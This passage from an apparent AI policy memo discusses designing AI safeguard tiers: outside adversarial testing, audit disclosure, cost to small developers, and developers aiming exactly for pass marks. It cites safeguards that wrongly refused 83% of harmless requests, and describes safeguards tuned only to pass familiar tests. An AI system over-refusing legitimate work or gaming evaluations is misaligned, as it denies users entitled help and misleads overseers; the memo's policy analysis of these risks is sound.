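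Outsiders should then look for the cheapest combination that passes. Part of this search needs only a spreadsheet. Azevedo and colleagues built a tool that finds every way to divide a safety requirement among a car's components and ranks the results by cost. It found 125 ways for a simplified model of one wheel's brakes. The tool discards any solution that costs more because it exceeds the requirement, since a cheaper one satisfies the standard equally well.

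Developers trying to meet an AI tier are likely to reason the same way. The tier's writers should therefore run the search before they publish, and ask whether they would accept every developer choosing the least demanding result. For the invented tier, the search takes a few minutes and immediately turns up (3, 0, 3).

Reviewing a spreadsheet can't reveal that one administrator's account controls two safeguards, so outsiders also need to attack the system. They could earn a reward for finding any combination that meets the written requirements but fails in practice. Developers would have to pay the testers and spend staff time giving them access. They would also have to accept results they dislike, which may be harder. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside findings. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check of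 their safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.

Brundage and colleagues would give the company a formal chance to correct an auditor's factual errors, but no undue influence on the conclusions. They also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Auditors can do this partly by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly.

### Are these rules too rigid?

Most of this tier's rules specify the attacker and the pass mark, and leave the choice of technology to the developer. A developer that invents a better way to protect weights can use it as soon as it has the evidence. Anthropic gave up its lists of future controls partly because it found them too rigid, and this flexibility is a response to anyone who makes the same complaint about this tier.

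Caputo and colleagues describe a more flexible system, in which developers choose their own safeguards as long as they bring the total risk down to a level society accepts. This would reward companies for finding cheaper protection, but it requires good estimates of how much each safeguard reduces the risk, which nobody has for many threats. The memo suggests that a regulator might do better to mandate certain safeguards while the science is immature, or if it doesn't trust companies to balance cost against risk. It adds that security against theft may be worth mandating whatever it costs. A tier can therefore be strict about theft and become more flexible about other threats as measurement improves.

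New requirements can also be phased in. Euro NCAP's five-star threshold for safe driving is 60% in 2026 and 70% in 2027, and later rises to 80%. This gives car makers time to redesign their cars. AI developers could have a similar transition, though it would have to be much shorter for a model that is already dangerous.

Strict safeguards can also make a product worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards separately and estimated that the combined set would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. A tier could limit wrongful refusals. Similarly, Euro NCAP may withhold a car's rating if its warnings and interventions are unacceptable to drivers.

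### Can smaller developers afford it?

An extra $5 million means little to a leading AI company, but it could stop a small one from releasing its best model. If only a few companies can afford to meet the tier's requirements, the rules will also protect those companies from competition.

However, the tier applies only to models with dangerous abilities, and most small developers don't have one. If a small developer does have one and it is stolen, it can cause as much harm as a model stolen from a large company. It makes more sense to reduce the cost of compliance than to lower the minimum. For example, several developers could pay for a shared set of tests, or rent secure computing from a company that has already passed the theft tests. One break-in at that provider could expose several companies' models, so testers would have to examine it especially carefully.

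Small companies can at least write good commitments. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. G42 scored 38% for governance, compared with 12% for Google DeepMind. But a company with less capable models may find it easier to promise safeguards that it doesn't yet have to provide, so we can't infer much from these scores about the cost of keeping the promises.

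### Would disclosure help attackers?

If one developer scores 3 for theft and another scores 2, a thief who reads the published scores knows which to try first. This is another reason to have a minimum. Under the original rule, publishing (3, 0, 3) would have shown criminal gangs where to find unprotected weights. Under the new one, such a gang should succeed at most 5% of the time, even against a developer with the weakest published score.

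Developers also don't need to publish the details that attackers would find most useful, such as how a monitor decides what to flag. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and sometimes regulators, should get an auditor's full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A few auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies already share secrets similarly with financial auditors, possible buyers and the people they hire to break into their networks.

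Secrecy can still hide bad news, as METR found when it read Anthropic's internal risk report. Auditors should therefore say publicly whether the hidden evidence makes the safeguards look better or worse. Doing so would give an attacker little help. If they find a serious weakness, they could keep it private until a fixed repair deadline and then describe it publicly in general terms.

### When developers aim for the score

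Any published pass mark gives people a reason to reach it and stop. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examined the scores of 5,238 LEED projects and found large jumps in the number of projects wherever one more point earned a higher level.

| Level | Points needed | Buildings one point short | Buildings with exactly enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 33 | 66 | 494 |
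| Gold | 39 | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum | 52 | 1 | 65 |

There was no significant jump at 43 points, where no level begins. Matisoff and colleagues estimate that 15% to 20% of the buildings scored higher than they would have without the thresholds, and conclude that the thresholds made those buildings greener. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use tiers, but the study counted points, and some of the extra points may have come from minor additions such as bike racks.

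The economic model in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) predicts this kind of bunching. In the model, when a test is pass/fail, some people give up and everyone else produces exactly the minimum quality. If the rating also shows how far someone exceeds the minimum, some people do more, unless the minimum is so high that nobody wants to exceed it. This is a good reason to publish (3, 2, 2) instead of a simple pass.

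Large rewards make the problem worse. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) models sellers who can pay to raise their ratings. If the reward for reaching a threshold is large enough, it attracts sellers from every lower rating, and those who might have paid for a modest improvement either aim for the threshold or don't try to improve. An AI tier that decides whether a company can sell its best model offers a very large reward. Developers with poor safeguards will therefore be among those trying hardest to pass, and assessors should expect some of the scores just above the threshold to be the least reliable.

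A developer that aims for exactly 2 isn't gaming the tier if safeguards that score 2 stop the stated attacker. But it might train its safeguards to pass a familiar test and leave them weak against everything else. Testers can make that much harder by using new attacks each time and by retesting without warning after the model is on sale.
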